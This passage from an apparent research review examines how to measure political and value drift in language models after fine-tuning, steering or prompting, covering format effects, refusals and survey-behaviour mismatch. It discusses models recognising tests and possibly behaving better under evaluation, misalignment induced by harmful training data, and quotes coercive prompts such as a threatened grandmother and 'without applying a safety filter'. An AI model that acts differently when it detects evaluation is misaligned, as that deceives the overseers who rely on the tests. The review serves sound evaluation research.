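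It is less clear that recognising a researcher changes the answers. An introduction from an AI audit researcher made almost no difference, as one would expect if the models had assumed a researcher all along. But introductions from a student, a retiree and an ordinary American also made little difference. On the 30 most partisan items, these three changed the distance between the models' answers and Democrats' answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the introduction from a conservative Republican. If the models had been tailoring their answers to academics, a retiree should probably have received noticeably different ones.

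The asker matters most when an edit changes how much a model tailors its answers to please people. Developers often train models to flatter less. If the unedited model leans left partly because it predicts that the asker wants left-leaning answers, this training could move its survey answers to the right without changing its politics in any other sense. A developer can check for this by giving both versions the survey twice, once with a progressive asker and once with a conservative one. If the gap between the two sets of answers is smaller after the edit, the model now adapts its answers less to the asker, and some of the shift under the ordinary prompt may have the same cause.

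Kaplan tested directly whether recognising a test affects measurements of drift. Two judge models rated how likely the questions about self-interest, oversight and harmful requests were to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was about 6 out of 7. If recognising a test had suppressed the drift, answers to the most test-like questions should have drifted least. Across the 30 questions about self-interest, the correlation between this rating and drift was essentially zero.

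This evidence is reassuring but limited. Nearly all the questions looked like tests and none came from real users, so the comparison was between obvious tests and slightly less obvious ones. The questions also concerned a model's behaviour, and opinion polls may work differently.

Some edits also changed how often the model mentioned being tested. Qwen3.5-9B explicitly mentioned it in the reasoning before its answers for 11 to 15 per cent of questions, both unedited and after training on medical advice of any quality. The figure rose to 34 per cent after training on risky financial advice. It reached 75 per cent when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful medical advice, yet the answers in that condition showed no drift, so a model can evidently mention a test without changing its answers. Kaplan chose the word list for these counts after seeing the data, so they are best treated as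 exploratory.

None of this covers a model that deliberately behaves better when it recognises a test. Other researchers have trained a model to act differently under evaluation, so an edit can create this problem. No comparison of such a model's answers to recognisable survey questions would be reliable.

### Paraphrased, new and private questions

The easiest remedy is to reword the items. This makes exact recall less useful, but the items are still recognizable as a survey. When Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the personality items, the models shifted towards desirable answers about as much as before. Reversing the items, so that agreement indicated less of the trait, roughly halved that shift.

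Rewording also changes what the battery measures. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the Political Compass, the gap between GPT-3.5's Spanish and English scores vanished. The gap may have come from the model's familiarity with the original wording, or small differences in wording may affect the scores. People respond to wording too, so human answers to the original items apply only approximately to the reworded ones. Paraphrases are probably most useful as a check. A developer can give the original and reworded items to the model before and after the edit, and look more closely if the edit shifts answers to one set much more than the other.

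Changing the questionnaire's format can help reduce socially desirable answering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a questionnaire that makes the model choose between statements matched for how good they sound, so it can't simply pick the flattering one. However, the model's scores are then no longer directly comparable with those of people who took the ordinary questionnaire.

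Using entirely new questions prevents a model from recalling them or their results, but a developer would then have to survey people to learn which answers Democrats and Republicans prefer. With 100 respondents from each party and answers that split about 60 to 40, the measured gap between the parties would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show which party favors an answer more on questions that divide the parties strongly, but not on other questions.

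New polls offer both fresh questions and human answers. Bang and colleagues collected 250 such questions from nine pollsters in nine countries, but most concerned politics around one American election, and only 113 had published results by party. Some new polls also repeat old questions. Among 246 questions from one weekly American poll, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one week and 28 on the others. A developer who needs fresh questions should therefore leave out regular ones, such as presidential approval.

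Parliamentary votes are another source of new test items. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, along with the parties' votes on them. It includes every motion from a given period so that nobody can handpick the topics. Older votes may be in a model's training data, but parliaments keep producing new ones. However, this method compares models with parties, whose votes can differ from their supporters' views.

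Keeping the questions private keeps them out of training data for longer, but outsiders then can't check whether the wording is fair or repeat the test. Publishing them allows both, but later models may then be trained on them. This could happen with Graham and colleagues' own questions, which were new to GPT-4.1 but are now public. Even private questions reach the provider whenever a researcher sends them to a hosted model.

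A reasonable compromise is to keep a published questionnaire, so that results can be compared with people's answers and with earlier edits, and add a smaller private set of questions on the same subjects. After each round, the developer can publish some of the private questions and replace them with new ones, but never between the measurements taken before and after a single edit.

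## Does a forced choice measure an opinion?

Even a questionnaire that no model had seen before would make the model pick an answer from a list, which users rarely ask it to do. The pick can depend on the order of the options, the letters beside them and the instruction to choose, as well as on the statement itself, so it is weak evidence of a settled opinion. A developer can compare two versions of a model without showing that either has settled opinions, but only if the edit doesn't change how the order, letters and instruction affect the answers, and some edits do.

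### The objection of 2024

Röttger and colleagues made the best-known case against forced choices. They reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test and found that ten of them pressed the models to choose one of the four listed answers. In January 2024, they gave the test's 62 statements to ten models, listing the four answers but not pressing the models to choose one.

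Most of the models didn't choose a side. Zephyr, an open model, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, answered about three quarters of the statements. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies. Only 6 per cent were outright refusals. In 95 per cent, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 per cent it gave arguments for both sides. They argue that a side the model takes only when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about the model.

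They then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label of an option. The strongest added that if the model didn't comply, the researcher would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The same Mistral model now answered every item. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned these consequences, and the two GPT-4 models answered almost nothing under any instruction.

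Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the scores of the two models that answered most often. GPT-3.5 scored 1.7 points further left and 2.5 points more libertarian when it was told to state its opinion than when it was asked how it perceived each statement. Across ten wordings of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14.

Finally, Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. No statement showed the opposite pattern. This suggests a general habit rather than dozens of separate changes of view: the models may lean towards agreeing when given options, towards disagreeing in free text, or both.

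### What has changed since

Newer models answer survey questions much more often than older ones did. When Graham and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 to reply with a single letter, at most 0.1 per cent of any copy's replies were unusable.

Some researchers have also stopped relying on a single prompt. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations, sampled to cover 14 languages and a range of instructions, answer labels and option orders. For each statement, they read only the probabilities of the four answer labels. This method needs no threats, but the model can't decline, so it gets a score even if it would have written that it has no opinion.

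The researchers ran a second test, in English, in which the model replied in free text and then picked the option that best matched its reply. When models were told to play a left-wing authoritarian, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies contained a typical refusal phrase. When a reply ended with an explicit stance, the pick matched it 95 per cent of the time. But replying first may change the result. Scores differed from those for direct picks by about 0.7 points on each axis after an ordinary reply, which could be chance, and by 1.9 and 1.5 points after step-by-step reasoning. These differences are rough estimates because only 12 prompts per model were the same in both tests.

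The format still affects the scores. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the order of the options detectably affected scores on both axes in all but the smallest model. One prompt instructed the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the free-text test, this prompt moved the social scores of all 12 model variants towards authoritarianism by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

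Larger models respond more consistently to the content of the statements. In the largest Gemma model, 71 per cent of economic answers pointed left, where 50 per cent would mean no lean. The smallest scored 50 per cent, although it picked a "strongly" option for 79 per cent of economic statements. Once the researchers averaged over different option orders, these strong answers, which had no overall lean, put the model near the centre of the compass. An edit that damages a model could therefore make it look more moderate.

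### Letters, positions and the word "no"

Some models prefer a particular letter, whatever answer it labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau questionnaire about topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They kept the letters in place and shuffled the answers, so a model that responded only to the content would choose A half the time when there were two options and a quarter of the time when there were four. All 43 models showed a substantial bias toward A, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

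Swapping answers beside fixed letters changes each answer's letter and position together, so this test can't separate their effects. The researchers therefore also moved the letter A to other positions, and the preference for it remained. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this research, likewise concludes that the letter matters more than the position. Models differ in their preferences, so a developer can't correct for order with a standard adjustment. In experiments for *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models tended to favour later options. GPT-4.1 favours the first option.

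Averaging over all the orders removes these preferences, but it may leave little else to measure. In the census test, models without chat training then split their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. Chat-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to an even split than to the census figures on 19 of the 25 questions. An even split is reasonable when a question doesn't apply to a model, as with one about its health insurance. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in OpinionQA's polls, where models' answers tended to be closest to those of groups whose answers were most evenly spread, such as political moderates and people on low incomes. An edit that makes a model's answers more even could therefore seem to have made its views more moderate.

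Another problem is agreement bias, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which is estimated at 10 per cent. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this tendency by turning neutral two-option questions about legal texts into yes-or-no questions. In English, this increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent. When the question asked whether the model disagreed, four of the five still favoured "no", although "no" now meant agreement. Their bias seemed to be towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

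Röttger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on the Political Compass Test when the researchers negated the test's statements. A general tendency to agree or disagree could produce this result, because negating a statement reverses the effect of that tendency on the score.

### The first letter and the written answer

Reading the probability of each answer letter is quick, but the most probable letter may not match the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, using six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Among the Llama 2 models, the most probable letter differed from the written answer in 66 per cent of cases for the smallest and 13 per cent for the largest. One reason is that the smallest model declined to answer about half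 the questions in its written replies. When a model is likely to begin with "Sure" or an apology, the letter probabilities describe a reply it is unlikely to give.

Including an example in the prompt skewed the results further. When a made-up question with the answer "C" came first, the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt just told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were more evenly spread.

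When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers also changed less than the most probable letters for five of the six models. Some of this stability may come from refusals, because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers are more stable than first letters when the format changes, except in a model where the two usually match.

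An edit that changes a model's manner may look like a change in its views. If a developer makes a model chattier, its replies may begin differently, and the letter probabilities may shift even if the model would still end up choosing the same option. Graham and colleagues calculated their Political Compass and Wahl-O-Mat scores from letter probabilities. The mismatch between those probabilities and the models' eventual choices is probably small, since their copies of GPT-4.1 nearly always gave a letter when told to.

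### When an edit changes the format effect

A model's preference for the first option cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if the edit doesn't change that preference. Graham and colleagues' two-option test shows that an edit can change it. Each copy of GPT-4.1 answered the test's 159 questions five times with the options in each order.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Left-coded picks, right-coded option first | Left-coded picks, left-coded option first | Average | Questions whose majority answer depends on the order |
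|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61% | 78% | 70% | 18% |
| Right-leaning economics | 23% | 62% | 42% | 40% |
| Right-leaning economics, chatty | 28% | 38% | 33% | 23% |
| Left-leaning economics | 84% | 87% | 86% | 4% |

The unedited model tended to pick whichever option came first, and this tendency was more than twice as strong in the copy trained on academic right-leaning economics. In the original order, with the right-coded option first, the edit seems to lower the share of left-coded picks by 0.38. With the left-coded option first, the drop is 0.16, and the average across the two orders is 0.27.

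The shifts of −0.27 and −0.38 differ because the edit changed how much the order of the options affects the model's picks. Let c be the share of left-coded picks averaged over both orders, and b the gap in that share between the two orders. With the right-coded option first, the share is c − b/2, so the measured shift is the change in c minus half the change in b. If the edit doesn't change b, b doesn't affect the measured shift, however large it is. Here, b rose from 0.18 to 0.40, and half of that rise is 0.11, the difference between the two shifts.

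A fixed order can understate a shift as well as exaggerate it. It slightly understated the shift for the chatty right-leaning answers (−0.34 instead of −0.37), and it made the balanced economics control seem to have no effect.

It is not clear why the order effect changes, but possibly it is because order has less effect on a model with strong preferences. Suppose that putting an option first doubles its odds and putting it second halves them. A model with no other preference then picks the option 67 per cent of the time when it comes first and 33 per cent when it comes second. A model that otherwise favours the option nine to one picks it 95 and 82 per cent of the time, so the gap shrinks from 33 points to 13 although the order bias is the same. This could explain why the left-trained copy was nearly insensitive to order, but it is less convincing for the right-trained copy. The copy trained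 on balanced answers was also less one-sided overall than the unedited model, yet the order changed its majority answer on only 14 per cent of questions.

### Refusals as missing answers

An edit can also change how often a model answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put all 1,506 OpinionQA questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent in March and 22.1 per cent in June. On one question, the March version predicted that the US would become less important in the world, while the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they couldn't tell whether the drop was intended.

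The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered almost every question, but 27 per cent of the answers differed between them. Running the same version twice changed only 3 per cent of answers for March and 7 per cent for June, so most of the difference between versions was not due to chance.

Leaving refusals out of the average can make a model seem to have changed its views when it has only stopped answering some questions. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), the unedited model averages 0.3 on 50 contentious questions and 0.5 on 50 less contentious ones, for an overall average of 0.4. If the edited model declines the contentious questions and answers the rest as before, its average rises to 0.5 and it seems to have moved right. Comparing only the questions that both versions answered corrects this error, but it limits the comparison to the less contentious half of the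 survey, where drift may be least likely.

Dropping refusals can also hide a change. Suppose a model answers one question ten times, giving each of two answers five times. After an edit, it declines eight times and gives each answer once. The measured shift is zero, though the model has largely stopped answering.

To find out how much the missing answers could change the average, a developer can fill them all in with the most left-wing option and then with the most right-wing one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the two averages equals the share of missing answers. For GPT-4 in June 2023, that gap is 0.78, so a developer could learn almost nothing from the survey about the direction of its views. If only 2 per cent of answers are missing, the gap is 0.02, about the smallest shift that OpinionQA can detect under ideal conditions.

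The share of refusals for each topic, before and after the edit, is worth reporting separately. It should not include formatting mistakes. In another of their tests, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the answer, and its score for following the instruction was 0.5 per cent, down from 99.5 per cent in March. A strict scoring script could easily count such replies as refusals.

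### Does the comparison need a true opinion?

There is a good case for using forced choices to test edits. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to general claims, such as that a model is left-wing. A developer checking an edit makes the narrower claim that two versions of a model respond differently to the same question. For this claim, the question must work the same way for both versions, but the answers don't have to reflect a true opinion. This narrower claim also fits Röttger and colleagues' recommendation to limit claims to a specific setting.

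Whether forced choices can measure a change in opinion depends on format effects staying constant, and some evidence suggests they can. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared a model prompted to play members of different groups with OpinionGPT, which uses fine-tuned add-ons to express such groups' views. Reversing the answer scale affected both, without systematic differences, and the researchers attribute the effect to the underlying model, not to the fine-tuning or the prompt. But training on right-leaning economics more than doubled GPT-4.1's order effect, and Costa and Vicente found that training on insecure code made models choose the ends of a rating scale much more often. Developers therefore have to check whether format effects stay constant for each edit.

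The defence is strongest when an edit leaves the refusal rate, the order effect and the model's use of the scale roughly unchanged, all of which a developer can measure. It is weakest for edits to manner or character, such as making a model more agreeable, more decisive or more reluctant to discuss politics. These edits directly change how the model handles a forced choice, so its survey answers could change a lot without any change in its views on the issues.

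Even with a stable format, a shift may appear under one wording but not another, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Kamal and colleagues. It may also be absent from what the model writes for users.

Röttger and colleagues found that models gave the same answer to some statements however the prompt was worded, but changed their answers to others. If the unedited model agrees with a statement under all ten wordings and the edited model disagrees under all ten, that is much stronger evidence of a changed view than a flip on a statement where the unedited model's answers already varied.

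### Reordering, rewording and a way to decline

The easiest remedy is to ask every item with its answer options in both orders and average the two results, both before and after the edit. For an ordered scale, the developer should reverse the list rather than shuffle it, so that "a little" stays between "a lot" and "nothing at all", as in the examples in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023).

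Debevc and colleagues use four versions of each item: the original, one with the answers reversed, one with their labels reversed, and one with both reversed. Across these versions, a model that always picks the first option, or always picks A, scores at the centre of the compass. With the original order alone, a model that always picked the first option would strongly disagree with everything and look authoritarian. Reordering can't correct for a tendency to agree, because "agree" means the same wherever it appears.

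Testing two orders of the options may not be enough to remove position bias. *GYROval* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose one position up to 92 per cent of the time, and the researchers could remove the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. Reporting the gap between orders before and after the edit is also useful, because users may notice if it grows, for instance when they ask the model to choose between two products.

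Paraphrasing a question helps show whether a shift depends on its wording. *QSTN* (2025) describes a software tool that can automatically reword questions, swap in synonyms and reverse the options. The developer can then report how many paraphrases show a shift in the same direction. Adding negated statements would help expose a habit of agreeing, because a model that agrees with everything will agree with both a statement and its negation.

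Keeping only the most likely answer can make results look more stable than they are. When Debevc and colleagues lowered the temperature, the larger models' total variation hardly changed, but more of it came from small differences between prompts. Using full answer distributions is therefore safer, provided the model's written answers match them.

Including a "no opinion" option turns a refusal into an answer that a script can count. Wang and colleagues counted OpinionQA's "refused" option as a possible answer for this reason. But a cautious model may choose it nearly every time, leaving few other answers to compare. A developer can avoid this problem by running the survey both with and without the option. If the edit changes how often the model picks "no opinion" but not which side it picks when it must choose, the edit has probably affected its readiness to answer rather than its leanings.

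A task in the same format but without political or moral content can show whether the edited model can still use the format. For example, GPT-4o's perfect score on Costa and Vicente's number look-up task rules out a general failure to follow the questionnaire's instructions. But every question in that task had a right answer, and a preference for a particular letter or for the ends of a scale probably affects a model's answers most when it has no strong reason to choose one option over another.

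It would help to add arbitrary questions, such as which of two invented names to give an imaginary town, with the options shown in both orders. If the edited model picks option A much more often than the unedited model did, the edit has changed how the answer format affects the model's choices, and this change may explain some of the shift on the survey.

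## Do shifts on a questionnaire match what the model writes and does?

Users mostly ask a model for advice, have it draft letters and let it carry out tasks, so a shift in its questionnaire answers matters to them only if its ordinary output has shifted too. After fine-tuning, the two usually shift in the same direction, but the edit with the larger effect on one can have the smaller effect on the other. Some other kinds of edit shift only the questionnaire answers.

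### Survey answers and free text from the same models

Graham and colleagues gave eight edited copies of GPT-4.1 OpinionQA and open questions on ten subjects outside economics. A judge model scored the written answers from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). In the table, negative numbers are shifts to the right. The OpinionQA column shows the change in the difference between closeness to Democrats and closeness to Republicans.

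| Training data | Free text | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.039 |
| Right-leaning economics, chatty | −0.13 | −0.049 |
| Right-coded music | −0.22 | −0.105 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −0.013 |
| Balanced economics, chatty | −0.02 | −0.001 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.025 |
| Left-leaning economics, chatty | +0.16 | +0.026 |
| Left-coded music | +0.15 | +0.029 |

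All eight copies shifted in the same direction on both measures. This is good evidence that OpinionQA detected a change that also affects what the models write.

The sizes of the shifts in the two columns aren't comparable because the units differ. A free-text shift of 1 would take a model from one end of the judge's political scale to the other, while the OpinionQA shift can't exceed the distance between the two parties' answers. The free-text shift also depends on which model is the judge. For the same answers from the copy trained on left-leaning economics, it was 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge and 0.24 with GPT-4o.

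Ratios within each column can be compared even though the columns use different units. In free text, the left- and right-trained music copies were about as far apart as the two academic economics copies. On OpinionQA, the music copies were twice as far apart as the economics copies. A developer who used OpinionQA to compare the two kinds of data would therefore have overestimated how much music affected the model's writing relative to economics, at least as the judge measured it.

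Tone also affected the survey results and the free text differently. The chatty right-leaning answers shifted GPT-4.1 more than the academic ones did on all three published surveys, but less in free text, according to all four judge models. Perhaps a chatty model qualifies its views when it has room to write but can't when it must give a single letter, though nobody has tested this.

Differences in subject matter can't explain the whole mismatch, because Graham and colleagues adapted their two-option test from the open questions, and nine subjects appear in both. When the edit used academic right-leaning economics, answers about criminal justice shifted most in both formats and answers about cultural taste shifted least. But answers about morality shifted second most on the two-option test and second least on the open questions.

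Free-text and forced-choice shifts agreed less closely for Gemma-3 12B, with a rank correlation of about 0.69 across its 11 edits. The copy trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover chose left-coded options 12 percentage points less often than the unedited model, but its free text showed no detectable shift. The training may have changed how the order of the options affected the model, as it did in GPT-4.1, or changed leanings that appear only when the model has to choose.

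### Self-ratings, values and conduct

Even a model's answers to a researcher's open political questions don't directly measure how it behaves. Vaugrante and colleagues compared self-ratings with harmful replies in all 15 versions of their GPT-4.1 models, from unedited to retrained. They sent each model 320 provocative prompts, ten times each, and kept the reply to each prompt that GPT-4.1 rated most harmful. They also asked each model in several formats whether it was harmless or harmful, good or evil, and so on. In one format, the model chose between two traits by answering an unrelated question in the language that stood for one of them.

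Models that rated themselves as more harmful generally were more harmful (rank correlation 0.79). Much of this agreement probably comes from the contrast between unedited models, which scored near zero on both measures, and badly damaged ones. Smaller differences are harder to detect from self-ratings. After corrective training, the trivia models' self-ratings averaged 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their measured harmfulness averaged 0.43. Most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller models, since the full-size model's measured harmfulness had fallen to 0.18. A developer who relied on self-ratings to check whether the training had worked could have released models that still gave harmful replies.

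The moral questionnaire was a worse guide than these direct questions. Insecure code raised average harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.39, but on the questionnaire it only strengthened the moral leanings present before the edit.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models on survey answers and looked for changes outside the survey. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten values, such as security, achievement and conformity. For each value, they trained a copy each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B to give that value's statements the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, and to rate the others as before. They trained a control copy on the same statements with the ratings unchanged.

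The training carried over to new statements, where ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by less than 0.6. The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a poster who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the poster. GPT-4o had labelled each post with a value and an expected verdict, and two people who checked a sample found most of the labels reasonable.

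Averaged over the seven values with enough posts, the verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models, by 5.1 points for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama and 18.5 for Qwen3. A complete switch from one verdict to its opposite would count as 200 points, so even Qwen3's gain is equivalent to moving only about 9 per cent of the probability from one verdict to the other.

Conformity is the most useful case for anyone who relies on surveys. After training, all three models rated it much lower, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. The wording of the statements seems to be the cause, since most were about following rules and showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe actions, the verdicts moved in the expected direction. Making the opposite change to the statements for three other values weakened their effect on the verdicts.

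Text adventure games gave similarly mixed results. Training the models to value achievement less lowered their scores relative to the control copy in all three cases. Training against power had no consistent effect, and Llama's measured power-seeking went up. *Survey-to-Behavior*, the first version of the paper, described the shifts in behaviour as "substantial". The current version makes the narrower claim that transfer depends heavily on the model and the value, which fits the results better.

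These experiments concern the values that the training was meant to change. They don't show whether the small shifts in the other values' ratings came with any shift in the verdicts, which a developer looking for opinion drift would need to know.

### When the model reasons first

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which can hide the effect of an edit. Kaplan took the copies of Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical advice and tested them with and without reasoning. The table shows how far their self-interest scores fell below that of the copy trained only on correct advice, and how often they gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

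| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in self-interest score, reasoning off (points) | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Fall in self-interest score, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on data that was three-quarters harmful was indistinguishable from the copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same copy's score fell by 30 points. Even a little reasoning hid most of the fall. In a separate run with the same share of harmful data, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

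The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2 per cent of replies. Kaplan suggests that the edit may mainly have changed direct answers, because the training examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. Both may be true. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, seemed to hide some of the shift, but less than real reasoning did. Reasoning also pushed every copy's score towards the maximum, which left less room for differences, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

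Researchers usually run an opinion survey by reading the probabilities of the answer letters straight after the question. As in the test with reasoning off, the model has no chance to reason, so the survey could show a large shift that users of the reasoning model would rarely see. Conversely, a survey run with reasoning on could miss a shift that appears when a business shortens or disables reasoning to save money.

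It is uncertain how far this applies to political opinions. Safety training favours a particular answer to Kaplan's questions about self-interest, but it may not favour one to a question about gun laws, so reasoning might have less to restore. Graham and colleagues tested only models that don't reason, but their training answers contained no reasoning either. If the training format is the cause, the same data could shift a reasoning model's one-letter answers much more than the answers it gives after reasoning.

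Kaplan recommends testing a reasoning model both with and without reasoning. Surveying it with reasoning takes a lot of computation. The model writes its reasoning first, so the developer has to let it finish before recording an answer, and repeat each item to see how much the answer varies. Ten runs of OpinionQA with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per item would generate about 15 million tokens for each version of the model. Using a random sample of items would require less computation but give less precise results.

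### Describing a trait and acting on it

Even without reasoning, a model's description of itself can change while its choices stay the same. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether the patterns that developers add in activation steering affect both what a model reports about itself and what it chooses. They used two questionnaires and two gambling games that psychologists designed for people. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and a losing card ends the round. In the other, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst.

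Researchers used patterns to steer four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded that of random patterns. Patterns built from descriptions of risk-taking people, or of personalities associated with risk, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed the models' choices in none of 40. Patterns built from the model's own choices in a game changed those choices in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

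Patterns built from instructions to take risks in a particular game seemed to affect both. Part of this effect came from the wording, since "take maximum risks" also suggests choosing a large number. After the researchers removed such cues from the patterns, only 32 per cent of the effect on choices remained.

They could also combine a pattern that affected choices with one that affected self-description. When they set the two against each other, the models' reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent of cases, so a steered model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more.

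Differences in the length or form of the answers can't explain this gap, because the researchers read both the questionnaire ratings and the game choices from the probabilities of short answers. The games are also an imperfect standard, since a pattern built from choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other. These models may therefore have no single tendency towards risk-taking for a questionnaire to predict.

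Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar gap with more ordinary requests. They gave eight open models questionnaires about values and personality. They then calculated how likely each model was to write each of five possible replies to each of 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas. Ratings from 681 people had linked the replies to values and personality traits, so the researchers could rank each model's values and traits both by its questionnaire answers and by its likelihood of writing each reply.

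Two questionnaires about the same values or traits gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality, but the correlations between questionnaires and replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with, so the replies were at least partly related to what the questionnaires measure. One likely reason for the difference is that questionnaire items make their subject obvious, which lets a model answer consistently and in a socially desirable way.

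If the mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its realistic replies were constant, it would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. Song and colleagues found that it was not constant when a prompt told a model to play a person from a particular demographic group. The model's questionnaire answers shifted much as real people's answers differ between groups, but its probabilities for the realistic replies showed no such shifts. For this kind of edit, the questionnaire misrepresented the change as well as the starting point.

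### Where the two agree

The results differ by kind of edit, by model and by the way the model answered.

| Edit | Models | Answers compared | Did they move together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on opinions or tastes | GPT-4.1, Gemma-3 12B | Single letters and free text, no reasoning | Mostly in direction, less so in size |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data, then repair | Three sizes of GPT-4.1 | Self-ratings and free text | Yes after damage, not always after repair |
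| Fine-tuning on value ratings | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Ratings and probabilities of verdicts | For most values, not for conformity |
| Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice | Qwen3.5-9B | The same questions with reasoning off and on | Only from 90% harmful data upwards |
| Steering with descriptions of a trait | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Ratings and choices in games | No |
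| Prompts describing a demographic group | Eight open models | Ratings and probabilities of written replies | No |

Shifts on a questionnaire match what the model writes and does best after fine-tuning and worst after steering or a change of prompt. It is too early to attribute this to the kind of edit, because the studies also used different models and different tests of behaviour. Nie and colleagues offer some evidence that the kind of edit matters, since fine-tuning changed the Reddit verdicts, while steering with patterns built from their value statements hardly changed them.

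Another possible explanation is that an edit mostly affects output similar in form to the material used to make the edit. Edits based on descriptions of a trait change the model's self-descriptions, edits based on choices in a game change its choices in that game, and training on answers without reasoning changes its answers without reasoning. This would also explain why training on short conversations about music could affect free-text answers about politics, which have a different subject but much the same form. If so, a survey is least informative about tasks that look nothing like the training data, such as long documents or agentic work.

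### What would validate a battery

A questionnaire that has long been used with people may not work for models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that some standard validation methods rely on meaningful differences between individuals in a human sample. It recommends behavioural tests close to the tasks a model performs in practice, and calls for evidence from these tests before anyone interprets a questionnaire score.

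To show that a survey is valid for checking edits, a study has to measure changes. It would make many edited copies of a model, including some with control edits, and measure the shift in each copy's survey answers and the shift in its output on realistic requests about the same subjects, such as a briefing on gun laws or advice about a family dispute. The reasoning setting and system prompt should match those that users will get. The survey would be valid for this purpose if shifts in its answers predicted shifts in output for edits that weren't used to work out the relationship.

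The study should compare edits that push in the same direction, because combining opposite edits makes the questionnaire seem to match the model's behavior more closely than it does. Across Graham and colleagues' eight copies of GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between the OpinionQA and free-text shifts is about 0.88, but this mostly reflects the difference between left-trained and right-trained copies. Among the three left-trained copies, the two measures give exactly opposite rankings, although the OpinionQA differences are too small to mean much.

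A study would need about 30 independent edits to detect a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent power. This is feasible, since Hunter and colleagues have already analysed 237 successful trait edits. The study should also report misses and false alarms separately, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing for the developer, whereas a missed change may reach users.

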